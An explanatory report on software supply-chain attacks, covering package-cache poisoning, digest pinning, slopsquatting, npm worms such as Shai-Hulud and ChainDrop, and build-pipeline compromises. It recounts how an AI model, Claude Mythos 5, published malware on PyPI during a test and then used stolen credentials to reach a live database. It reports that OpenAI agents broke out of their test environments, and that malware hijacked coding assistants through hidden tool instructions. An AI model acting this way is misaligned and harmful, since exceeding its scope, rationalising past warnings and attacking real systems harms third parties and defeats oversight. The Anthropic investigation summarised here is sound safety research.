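|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-6915 | 5 August 2024 | None, if the server let anonymous users add to the cache | Poisoned cache | Critical |
| CVE-2026-66384 | 12 August 2026 | A login | Data written outside its intended place in the image cache | Medium |
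| CVE-2026-69105 | 12 August 2026 | None | Untrusted package content stored in the cache | High |
| CVE-2026-69106 | 12 August 2026 | A login with few rights | Poisoned package metadata, which could lead to untrusted downloads | High |

JFrog gives a general weakness class for CVE-2026-69105 and CVE-2026-69106 but doesn't explain how either works, so they may not have the same exact cause as the other two. CVE-2026-69105 is a failure to properly verify that data is authentic. It affects only the 7.161 series of Artifactory, which suggests JFrog introduced it with newer code. CVE-2026-69106 concerns metadata, the information a server keeps about its packages. Installers use metadata to decide what to download, so an attacker who can alter it may not need to change the package files.

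The agents exploited CVE-2026-66384, which was rated medium severity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists a score of 5.3 out of 10, based partly on the need for a login and the difficulty of the attack. JFrog (2026) scored CVE-2026-69105 at 8.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6915* (2024) gives the older flaw 9.3. These scores describe each flaw in general and don't account for a server whose users include hundreds of agents that can already log in and are good at difficult attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since added CVE-2026-66384 to its KEV catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026).

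Stepankin found a related problem in Sonatype's Nexus 2, where a confusing request could place a downloaded file among the server's internal records, allowing an attacker to run code on the server. He reports that all the package servers he examined parse URLs in their own ways and keep local copies of what they fetch, which together make cache poisoning possible.

### A tag accepts the swap, a digest rejects it

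Suppose two machines start containers from the invented image `rainbase`, and an attacker has poisoned the proxy they share. The genuine image has a digest beginning `41c9`, and the attacker's has one beginning `e07b`. One machine's settings name the tag `2.8`. The other's give the full genuine digest, which the operator recorded before the attack. In the worst case, the proxy answers both with the attacker's image:

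| Step | Machine that asks for tag `2.8` | Machine that asks for digest `41c9…` |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a manifest | Its hash is `e07b…` | Its hash is `e07b…` |
| Checks the manifest | Has no earlier digest to compare | Finds that `e07b…` differs from `41c9…` |
| Downloads the layers | Every layer matches the manifest | Doesn't get this far |
| Result | Starts the attacker's image | Stops with an error |

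Hash checks on the machine that uses the tag don't detect the swap. The distribution specification from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), which publishes standards for container images, describes the same sequence. The container software requests a tag, an untrusted registry returns a manifest, and the software checks each layer against that manifest. Every check passes because the attacker's manifest lists the correct hashes for the attacker's layers.

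The machine that pulls by digest may not get an error. It doesn't request the poisoned tag, so the proxy may find the genuine image in its storage or fetch it from the registry. If the proxy does return the wrong image, the digest check fails, which causes a delay but keeps the attacker's code from running.

The machine has to check the manifest against the digest it requested, not one the server supplies. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, once skipped this check. *Properly verify manifests and layer digests on pull*, a change to Docker's code, made Docker compare the manifest with the digest in the user's command and cancel the download if they differ. Because the check runs on the machine downloading the image, it still works if an attacker controls the whole proxy, as OpenAI's agents did by 13 July.

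npm projects can get similar protection from a lockfile. Stepankin writes that npm clients can't really do anything against a poisoned server, since an attacker can change the hashes stored there too. That is true of a first install. A project that recorded the hash of `is-even` before the attack can notice that the new download is different.

### Where digests stop helping

Like a lockfile, a digest offers no protection if it was already wrong when the operator recorded it. If the operator of the second machine had got the digest for tag `2.8` from the proxy after the attack and copied it into the settings, they would have recorded `e07b…`. The machine would then accept the attacker's image and reject the real one. *S16*, an issue filed on GitLab about a different cache, describes the same problem. Once a cache has stored the wrong content under a tag, it returns the digest of that content,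 so a client that relies on that digest finds no mismatch.

Taking the digest from the system that built the image is safer. Google Cloud shows how to capture it as the build finishes, before the image passes through any cache. For images built by someone else, an operator can get the digest from the original registry instead of the proxy. That avoids a poisoned cache, but it doesn't help if an attacker has already moved the tag at the registry.

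An attacker who can edit the file that lists the digests can replace `41c9…` with `e07b…`, and the comparison will then succeed. Operators who run code from AI models therefore need to keep that file, and any program that generates it, somewhere the sandboxes cannot write to.

In Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers, an administrator can install a rule that refuses any new container whose image has no digest. Google Cloud publishes an example rule that also covers the temporary containers used for setup and debugging. It checks only that a digest is present and has the right format, so it would accept both `e07b…` and `41c9…`. It also lets administrators exempt images whose names start with a chosen prefix, and a prefix that is too short could exempt images from registries that nobody meant to trust.

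Digests also don't prevent attacks on a container that is already running. On 19 July, after agents had broken into the systems that ran the tests, one agent took control of its CyberGym target by another route. OpenAI could not have prevented this by pinning every image to the correct digest.

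## The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI

OpenAI's agents needed a flaw in Artifactory to replace the CyberGym image, but anyone can register a package name that has no owner without exploiting a flaw. Public registries give an unclaimed name to the first person who asks for it, and that person then decides what everyone who installs the package receives. If a company's settings, a setup guide or a chatbot's answer already mentions the name, people may install the new package without further persuasion.

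During a security test, Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, published malware on PyPI under an unclaimed name it had found in a fictional company's setup instructions. The malware ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic at first thought the model had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, but took a much harsher view six weeks later.

### Private names on a public registry

In a dependency confusion attack, an installer fetches a stranger's public package instead of a company's private one with the same name. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the attack famous in February 2021. He got the idea from PayPal code that had ended up on GitHub, whose dependency list included names missing from npm. Birsan collected more such names from code that companies had made public by accident, and registered them on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry. His packages sent back little more than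 which machine they were running on. They ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, all of which allowed this kind of testing. The organisations paid him more than $130,000 in rewards.

The PyTorch attack of December 2022 was a malicious version of the same thing. PyTorch's developers publish a nightly build, a test version made from the latest code. At the time, the build needed a package called `torchtriton` from PyTorch's own registry. Somebody registered that name on PyPI, and from 25 to 30 December, people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip got the PyPI package instead. It could copy up to a thousand files from a user's home folder. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves.

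PayPal and PyTorch both had genuine packages, so they could have told the installer where to find them. The Mythos 5 case involved what BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026) calls a phantom dependency, a package that the instructions require but that nobody has published. Since no genuine copy exists, no registry setting can point the installer to one.

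### An offline exercise with an internet connection

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for Anthropic, supplied the environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that Mythos 5 was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the model therefore didn't have to break out of its environment to reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

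In the exercise, Mythos 5 found setup instructions for new developers that included installing a Python package from PyPI, but the package did not exist. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the fictional company's machines would install it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the designers intended this as the solution, but finds it plausible. If the registry had been an imitation inside a sealed network, publishing the package would have harmed nobody.

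The model had settled on the plan by its 69th action. Carrying it out took more than 1,300 further actions, most of them spent trying to get a PyPI account. The model needed an email address to register, and email providers required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to get money to pay for one, and failed at both. Eventually it found an email provider that PyPI accepted.

Claude Mythos 5 then published three versions of the malicious package. PyPI's automated security systems removed it in less than an hour, by which time 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. The count is a poor guide to how many victims an ordinary attacker would get, because no real developer had the fictional company's instructions, so almost the only machines likely to install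 the package were ones that install every new package.

One of the scanners exposed working credentials to the code it was checking. The malware sent them to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though its job was to find unsafe ones. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

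Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed at the time. OpenAI's disclosure later prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 earlier test runs, and it found this one on 24 July. It also found two other incidents, in which different Claude models had broken into real organisations. By 30 July it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic has said the earliest incidents date back to April but has not disclosed the date of the PyPI run.

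### Anthropic changes its mind

Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet. At action 81 it noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked genuine. It then wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but went on to convince itself that it wasn't on the real internet. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. The date on the computers was also in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When the security scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

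In July, Anthropic largely accepted that this reasoning was a sincere mistake. It noted that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target wouldn't prove to a model that it had left the simulation. It described the three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). But it added that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths, whatever the model believed.

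In the longer assessment it published on 9 September, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. It now finds that the model showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic considers the PyPI run the most worrying of its incidents.

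Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, says that Anthropic had already given Congress the earlier view, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces this charge in a list of Calvin's criticisms. Read narrowly, the quoted statement is still compatible with the September assessment, which finds no sign that the model had any goal besides capturing the flag. But it does not address how much harm a model will do for the sake of a goal somebody gave it, which is the question that matters here.

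### Was the belief honest?

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Its researchers showed each tool output from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

The large gap probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies were asked directly, whereas the 1% counts only remarks that the model volunteered. The operator had also told the original model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and it was reasonable for the model to give that some weight. Still, in 72% of cases the model explicitly said that what it saw was part of the simulation. The prompt could justify that confidence at the start of a run, but hardly after hundreds of pieces of contrary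 evidence.

The researchers also stopped the saved run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero around the time the model published the malware, even though the evidence had not weakened and the model had only put more work into the plan.

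(The decline wasn't perfectly steady. When a transcript grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and after the second such replacement the figure jumped back to about 40%. After the first it had dropped.)

The model's answers also depended on how the researchers worded the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it conceded some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, called this "a lazy hedge" when challenged, and lowered it to between 1 and 2% without being given any new evidence.

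The model's answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of one stable belief, and the model may not have had one. None of this proves that it lied deliberately, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### What made the model stop

Resampling tests a model's behaviour more directly than asking it questions does. Researchers change something in a saved transcript, restart the model from a later point, and repeat this many times to see how often it takes the same action. Anthropic did this around the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The reminders in the last two rows of the table also appeared near other harmful actions.

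| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| None | Said the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, acted outside the sandbox in about 45% |
| Technical signs of a real system | Said the target might be real in 88%, acted outside the sandbox about as often as before |
| A line stating that the host was on the public internet and not a replica | Never published by the planned route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% |
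| A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next step | Stopped at once in 90% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped at once in 40% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's first view. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation, signs of a real system should have made it less sure of that and less likely to continue. Those signs changed what the model wrote, but they had no clear effect on its actions. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

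One reasonable reply is that a model can say something might be real without believing that it is. A model that sincerely put the chance at 5% could mention it every time and still carry on. The third row partly supports this reply. A flat statement that the host was real did stop the original plan, so Mythos 5 wasn't simply indifferent to whether its victims existed.

Even a 5% chance of releasing malware to the public is a good reason to stop and check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tried to find out what environment it was in. The internal research model in one of the other incidents did, though it reached the wrong answer. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 was reckless holds even if the model's belief was completely sincere, so it is the more secure of the company's two conclusions.

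The reminders also suggest a simpler mechanism, which is momentum from the model's own activity. The model obeyed a scope instruction when it had just read it, but often ignored it after a few turns of its own activity. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. If an agent runs for thousands of steps, a rule stated only in the opening prompt may have little effect by the end.

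In a contrasting incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. It knew that the company was real and assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%. The original prompts did not clearly state what was off limits, and doing so would probably have helped in both cases.

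Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, one of the tools produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false output, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. The resampling has weaknesses too. The restarted model continues from a transcript in which it has already begun to misbehave, and other AI models graded most of the results.

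### Other evidence, and a possible cause

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate trouble with Mythos 5, in tests where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, AISI found that telling the model there was a real person on the other side did not reduce how often it attacked. That is worse than Anthropic's result, where one unambiguous line was enough to end the original plan. The task and wording differed, so the two findings may not conflict, but relying on a single sentence to stop this model would be unwise.

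METR, whose staff helped investigate the OpenAI incident, has an agreement with Anthropic to examine these cases independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and employees. A separate METR review from 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, so it can't confirm or refute the resampling results. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI run, so outsiders can at least judge the model's written reasoning.

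Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. One suspected cause is that models learn to expect simulations because so much of their training takes place in them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. This became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

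Anthropic admits to one mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one its employees found more usable, which had been trained without a few exercises meant to teach a model to accept that a task is impossible. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic has since started testing specifically for the tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. Its safety report on a later model, Mythos 5.2, has a section on this, according to the list of contents in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

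### Names that models invent

The missing package was named in a document that the exercise's designers presumably wrote on purpose. Slopsquatting doesn't require such a document, because language models invent package names by accident.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the install commands in each sample and by asking the model which packages the code needed, then checked the names against lists of real packages. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% were not on the lists. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

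An attacker can do little with a package name that a model invents only once. So the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. Names that come back every time are dangerous because an attacker can discover them by asking a model ordinary programming questions, and other people who ask similar questions are likely to receive them too.

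Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, showed in 2024 that people do install packages whose names models had invented. Models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist under that name, so he registered it on PyPI and left it empty. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also found the name in the installation instructions of an Alibaba project. The name could now spread without a model, and anyone following those instructions would have installed whatever Lanyado published.

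The models that Spracklen and colleagues tested are long out of date, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026. Current coding agents can also look a name up before they use it, but this catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. Once an attacker has, the lookup succeeds and the package installs without the error that a missing package would cause. The study would likewise have counted an invented name as genuine if somebody had already registered it.

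Registries have few ways to prevent this. npm rejects new names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation, but most of the invented names in the study weren't near-copies of real ones. A registry could block names that models are known to invent, but the list would change with every new model, and honest developers might want some of those names. A company can register the names it uses internally, but not names that nobody has thought of yet.

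Registries therefore mostly have to find malicious packages after someone publishes them. PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which blocks installs while administrators investigate. Fast removal should work fairly well against invented names, because each attracts installs slowly and PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package in less than an hour. Fast removal works less well against a patient attacker, who can publish a harmless package under the name, wait for projects to depend on it, and add malicious code in a later version.

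## Self-spreading malware in npm packages

Claude Mythos 5 published its malware under a package name that almost nobody had reason to install. An attacker who steals an established maintainer's credentials can reach far more people, because many projects already use that maintainer's packages. Attackers did this repeatedly on npm between August 2025 and October 2026, and most of their malware could then hijack other packages on its own.

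### From one stolen token to hundreds

Maintainers often publish to npm with a token, a secret string that the registry accepts in place of a password. An attacker who copies the token can add an install script to a popular package and release it as a new version under the maintainer's name. The library's code can stay unchanged, so programs that use it keep working and the attack is easy to miss. Projects whose version ranges allow the new release then install it, and the script runs unless their package manager blocks it.

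The malware becomes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, if the install script also searches each machine for npm tokens. Many people who install packages also publish their own. The worm can use each token it finds to look up which packages the token's owner is allowed to publish, then release infected versions of all of them.

If each stolen token leads to 100 newly infected machines, and one in 25 of those machines has a token the worm hasn't used yet, each token leads to four more. The first round adds 4 tokens, and the next three add 16, 64 and 256. After four rounds, the worm has infected 8,500 machines and has 341 tokens, including the first.

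Suppose npm removes the infected releases sooner, so that each token leads to only 20 infected machines. Each token then yields 0.8 new tokens on average, and the worm dies out after about five tokens. Defenders can stop a worm without catching every release if they push that average below one. Real worms also slow down on their own because they keep finding tokens they already have.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

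Nx, a build tool for managing large codebases, had between 3.5 and 4.6 million downloads a week at the time of the attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) explains that attackers stole the project's npm token through a flaw in its build pipeline.

The Nx team had some warning before the attack. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a proposed change introduced the flaw on 21 August, and the security researcher Adnan Khan posted about it publicly that evening. The team tried to undo the change the next day, but the vulnerable version remained accessible. The attacker took the token on 24 August and used it two days later to publish malicious versions of eight Nx packages.

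The first malicious package appeared at 6:32 p.m., apparently US Eastern time. A user reported the problem on GitHub about two hours later, and npm removed the packages at 10:44 p.m., so they were available for a little over four hours. Kurmi (2025) gives the same starting time in *s1ngularity* but says the packages were live for just over five hours. The project's publishing tokens remained valid until 11:57 p.m., which may explain the difference.

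The install script searched the victim's files for credentials and posted them to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, according to an advisory from the Nx maintainers quoted by The Hacker News (2025). It also looked for AI coding tools already on the victim's machine (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and instructed them to help search for secrets. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) notes that the script started these tools with an option that bypassed their built-in protections.

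An attacker who uses a victim's AI tool can describe the kind of file they want instead of listing every place it might be, and a coding assistant that reads many files doesn't look unusual on a developer's machine. It's unclear how much the AI tool added to the theft, because the script also did an ordinary search. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way, while Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call it one of the first.

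### Shai-Hulud

The Nx malware stole credentials but did not use them to publish new packages. A worm that appeared three weeks later did both, and it posted what it stole in public GitHub repositories named "Shai-Hulud". Krebs on Security (2025) reported that by 16 September 2025 the worm had infected at least 187 npm packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. Securelist (2025) later put the total at more than 500.

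The two attacks were probably connected. Wiz, a cloud security company, noticed that the first Shai-Hulud victims were people whose credentials the Nx malware had already stolen. If the attacks were connected, at least some of those credentials still worked weeks after their owners could have learned of the theft. The credentials had also been published in open repositories, where any other criminal could copy them. The worm also copied companies' private code repositories into public ones.

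A second version appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 infected packages with a combined total of over 20 million downloads a week. The average was about 25,000 per package, so most were fairly obscure. The new version ran before installation had finished, and on GitHub's build machines it could read secrets from memory while a job was running. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the versions from late 2025 could also wipe data.

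In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used a worm to infect more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some linked to the AI company Mistral. This wave started in a build pipeline rather than with a stolen credential. The next day, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, so other attackers no longer had to write their own.

### ChainDrop

The most important successor so far is ChainDrop, which began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a small library for storing data. Few developers install keyv deliberately, but much JavaScript software depends on it indirectly. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions in under four hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports a lower figure, over 1,300 versions. By either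 count, ChainDrop infected fewer packages than the November worm, but it did more damage to confidence in npm because three of the packages had about 150 million weekly downloads each.

| Attack | Date | Infected packages | How it started | Spread by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | 26 August 2025 | 8 | npm token stolen through a build pipeline | No |
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | 187 by 16 September, later over 500 | Stolen credentials, probably from the Nx attack | Yes |
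| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 24 November 2025 | 796 | Stolen credentials | Yes |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 11 May 2026 | Over 170 | Build pipeline | Yes |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | 444 | Hijacked GitHub account | Yes |

The attacker first used the keyv maintainer's GitHub account, which they controlled, to add the malware to the source code. The project's own pipeline then built it and published it to npm. The attacker didn't need an npm token for this because keyv used trusted publishing, which avoids long-lived tokens that could be stolen. Instead, npm accepts a short-lived credential from a build pipeline that the maintainer has registered in advance.

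The malicious release therefore came with a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source code and build pipeline that produced a package. The attestation correctly identified the project's repository and the attacker's change, but it couldn't show that the maintainer had never approved that change. By contrast, when attackers used a stolen npm token to hijack the popular library axios in March 2026, the missing attestation had been the clearest warning sign.

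Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) records a comment posted from the maintainer's own account at 09:08 UTC, warning that somebody's automated changes had added unexpected code and that nobody should publish until the repository had been investigated. The pipeline published the malicious version of keyv 27 minutes later.

#### How far it spread

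The first package that the worm infected by itself appeared at 09:38, about three minutes after keyv. By 13:20 the worm had infected 433 packages this way, in addition to the 11 the attacker had infected through the maintainer's account. A third of the 433 belonged to one company, ServiceTitan, so the worm may have needed only a few dozen tokens to reach them all. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), it spread through npm only with tokens that could publish packages without two-factor authentication.

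Likhith and Datadog disagree about these later packages. Likhith says that the worm attached provenance attestations of its own making. Datadog found that the code for this runs only in the pipeline of one particular project, and that packages infected with stolen npm tokens got no attestation. Datadog's account is more convincing because it traces the conditions under which each part of the code runs. If it's right, a missing attestation could still have given away most of the 433 packages, though not the first 11. (They also differ over a check for Russian-language computers. Likhith takes it as a sign of Russian-speaking operators, whereas Datadog found that the check never actually runs.)

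npm's public listing went back to a safe version of keyv at around 11:15, after about 100 minutes. Two infected packages, from Picsart and Deliveroo, were still the latest versions at 18:10, more than seven hours after the worm had reached those companies' packages.

The two billion monthly downloads cited in headlines measure how popular the packages normally are, and are a poor guide to how many machines ran the malware. At its usual rate, keyv would get about 1.5 million downloads across all versions in 100 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions, because npm projects normally accept only updates that keep the same first version number, and keyv had gone from 5.6.0 to 6.0.0. Other infected releases, such as flat-cache 6.1.24, were small updates that an ordinary version range would allow.

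StepSecurity, the company Likhith and Kurmi write for, searched about 44,000 public build runs from an eight-hour period for connections to the worm's server. Apart from its own tests, it found ten, all from Backstage, a project for building developer portals. All the runs searched used StepSecurity's monitoring tool, so the projects may be more careful than average, but the result suggests that infections were much rarer than the download figures imply.

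The attacker didn't change Backstage's lockfile, but some of Backstage's tests create a new application and install the latest version of every package, to check that a new user could do the same. The malware ran in those tests and contacted its server. StepSecurity found no evidence of lasting harm, because the jobs contained only a temporary GitHub credential that expired when they finished.

#### New ways to run, and a trap for defenders

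ChainDrop can also infect the computers of people who never install the package. It adds settings to a code repository that start the malware when somebody opens the repository in the editor VS Code or in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On GitHub, it makes these changes under the name "claude", so they look like the work of an AI assistant. Marinho (2026) points out in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that this endangers security engineers who download the repository to investigate it and AI agents asked to examine it.

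Smaller attackers have adopted the same idea. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) describes an October worm that also used automatic triggers in AI coding assistants. It got into 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, although the first researchers to study it thought it had affected only the attackers' own accounts.

The other change makes an infection harder to clean up. Victims of credential theft normally revoke the stolen credentials right away. ChainDrop leaves a small program on the machine that checks every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still works. If GitHub rejects the token, the program runs whatever code the attacker has supplied. Nobody can say in advance what that code will do, but with the May worm, revoking the token wiped the victim's home folder.

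Marinho recommends disconnecting the machine from the network first, which is safe because the program reacts only to an actual rejection from GitHub. The victim can then save the evidence, remove the malware and revoke the credentials, in that order. Waiting to revoke the credentials gives the worm more time to spread using stolen npm tokens. But the program, as he describes it, checks only the GitHub token, so a victim could probably revoke the npm tokens immediately from another computer.

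### Why developers' machines are worth attacking

A developer's laptop often holds the cloud keys, database passwords, private source code access and package-publishing tokens they need for ordinary work. An install script written by a stranger can usually reach these too. An attacker can use cloud keys to read a company's data or run up computing bills, and can sell whatever they don't use.

AI development environments also hold keys for paid AI models. ChainDrop looks for credentials for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and several other AI tools. Someone who steals such a key can use the model at the victim's expense and, depending on the account, may also be able to see data the victim has stored with the AI company.

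Build machines can be even more valuable to attackers than laptops, since a single job may hold the credentials to publish all of a company's packages. A worm from February 2026, which spread through 19 packages that imitated popular tools, including Claude Code, was clearly written with this in mind. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that its second stage waited 48 to 96 hours on an ordinary machine but started immediately on a build machine. The delay presumably made the malware harder to trace to the package that brought it in, but a build machine might no longer exist two days later.

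The February worm also tampered with AI coding assistants. It added a malicious server to the list of outside tools an assistant can use, and the server gave the assistant hidden instructions to read sensitive files and send out their contents. An assistant can usually read whatever its user can read, so the attacker gets the same access without stealing each key separately.

Companies that run AI agents in sandboxes can still be exposed through the software that controls the sandboxes. On 8 October 2026, researchers found malware in the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolation. The package had about 12,000 weekly downloads, and the malicious version was detected roughly 11 minutes after its release. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the attackers didn't break Tensorlake's isolation.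 They didn't need to, because developers install the package on their own laptops and servers, outside the sandbox and next to their real credentials.

### What npm changed, and what it costs maintainers

After the first Shai-Hulud worm, npm moved to require two-factor authentication from anyone publishing from their own computer, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*. This directly addresses how these worms spread, because malware can copy a token from a file but can't press the button on a security key.

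Requiring a person to confirm each release is difficult for maintainers because many projects publish automatically, sometimes dozens of packages at once. They would have to give that up or keep someone on hand. npm therefore offered tokens that skip this confirmation, and ChainDrop needed exactly these tokens. In the 2026 notice that introduced npm's new default of blocking install scripts, GitHub also announced that it would phase the tokens out. They were still in use in August, when Elastic advised maintainers to avoid them where possible.

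Trusted publishing is npm's alternative for automated releases. It removes the long-lived token, but a maintainer has to set it up correctly and then depends on the security of their GitHub account and pipeline. The keyv attack is a good reason for maintainers to be wary of this tradeoff, because keyv's pipeline published the attacker's code without anyone confirming the release. Someone who publishes by hand with a security key has a chance to notice a strange change before it goes out.

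In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw in trusted publishing that could sometimes let an attacker publish new versions of another person's package without stealing anything. If the maintainer had given up the GitHub repository name that npm was set to trust, for example by renaming or moving the project, the attacker could register that name. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), and GitHub says it has shipped fixes.

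npm also scans packages for malware, which costs maintainers less effort than new login rules. In September 2026, however, the security company Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases that had got past the scanning. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that researchers had already documented that payload.

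## Attacks through build pipelines: Cline and LiteLLM

The attacks on Nx and keyv, and the worm of May 2026, all went through build pipelines. An attacker can usually do more from a pipeline than from a developer's laptop. A pipeline that makes releases must have some way to publish them, while many laptops hold no publishing token. The pipeline also runs code from many people, including outside contributors and the makers of testing tools, often with nobody watching. Users tend to trust what it publishes because it carries the project's name, and many of their machines install it automatically.

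In February and March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish unauthorized versions of two AI development tools, Cline and LiteLLM. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose pipeline let an AI model run commands after reading text from strangers. LiteLLM is a Python library that many applications use to call AI models from different companies. Its pipeline ran a security scanner that attackers had apparently compromised.

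### Tags, caches and secrets

A pipeline divides its work into jobs, and each job into steps. On GitHub, a step can be an action, which is pipeline code that someone else publishes. Many pipelines request actions by version tag. As with container images, whoever controls the action can move the tag to different code, and every pipeline that uses the tag will then run the new code without any change to its own settings. Requesting an action by commit hash is safer because the hash identifies one exact state of the source code.

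Shared caches are another weakness, because a job without permission to publish can still tamper with a release if the release job reads from the same cache.

Pipelines also commonly keep the publishing token in an environment variable, which every program in the same environment can read. Giving the token to only one step doesn't fully protect it if the steps share a machine. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), malware on GitHub's build machines could get administrator rights without a password and search for secrets in the memory of the program running the job. Publishing from a separate machine that runs nothing else is safer.

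### The agent that read Cline's issues

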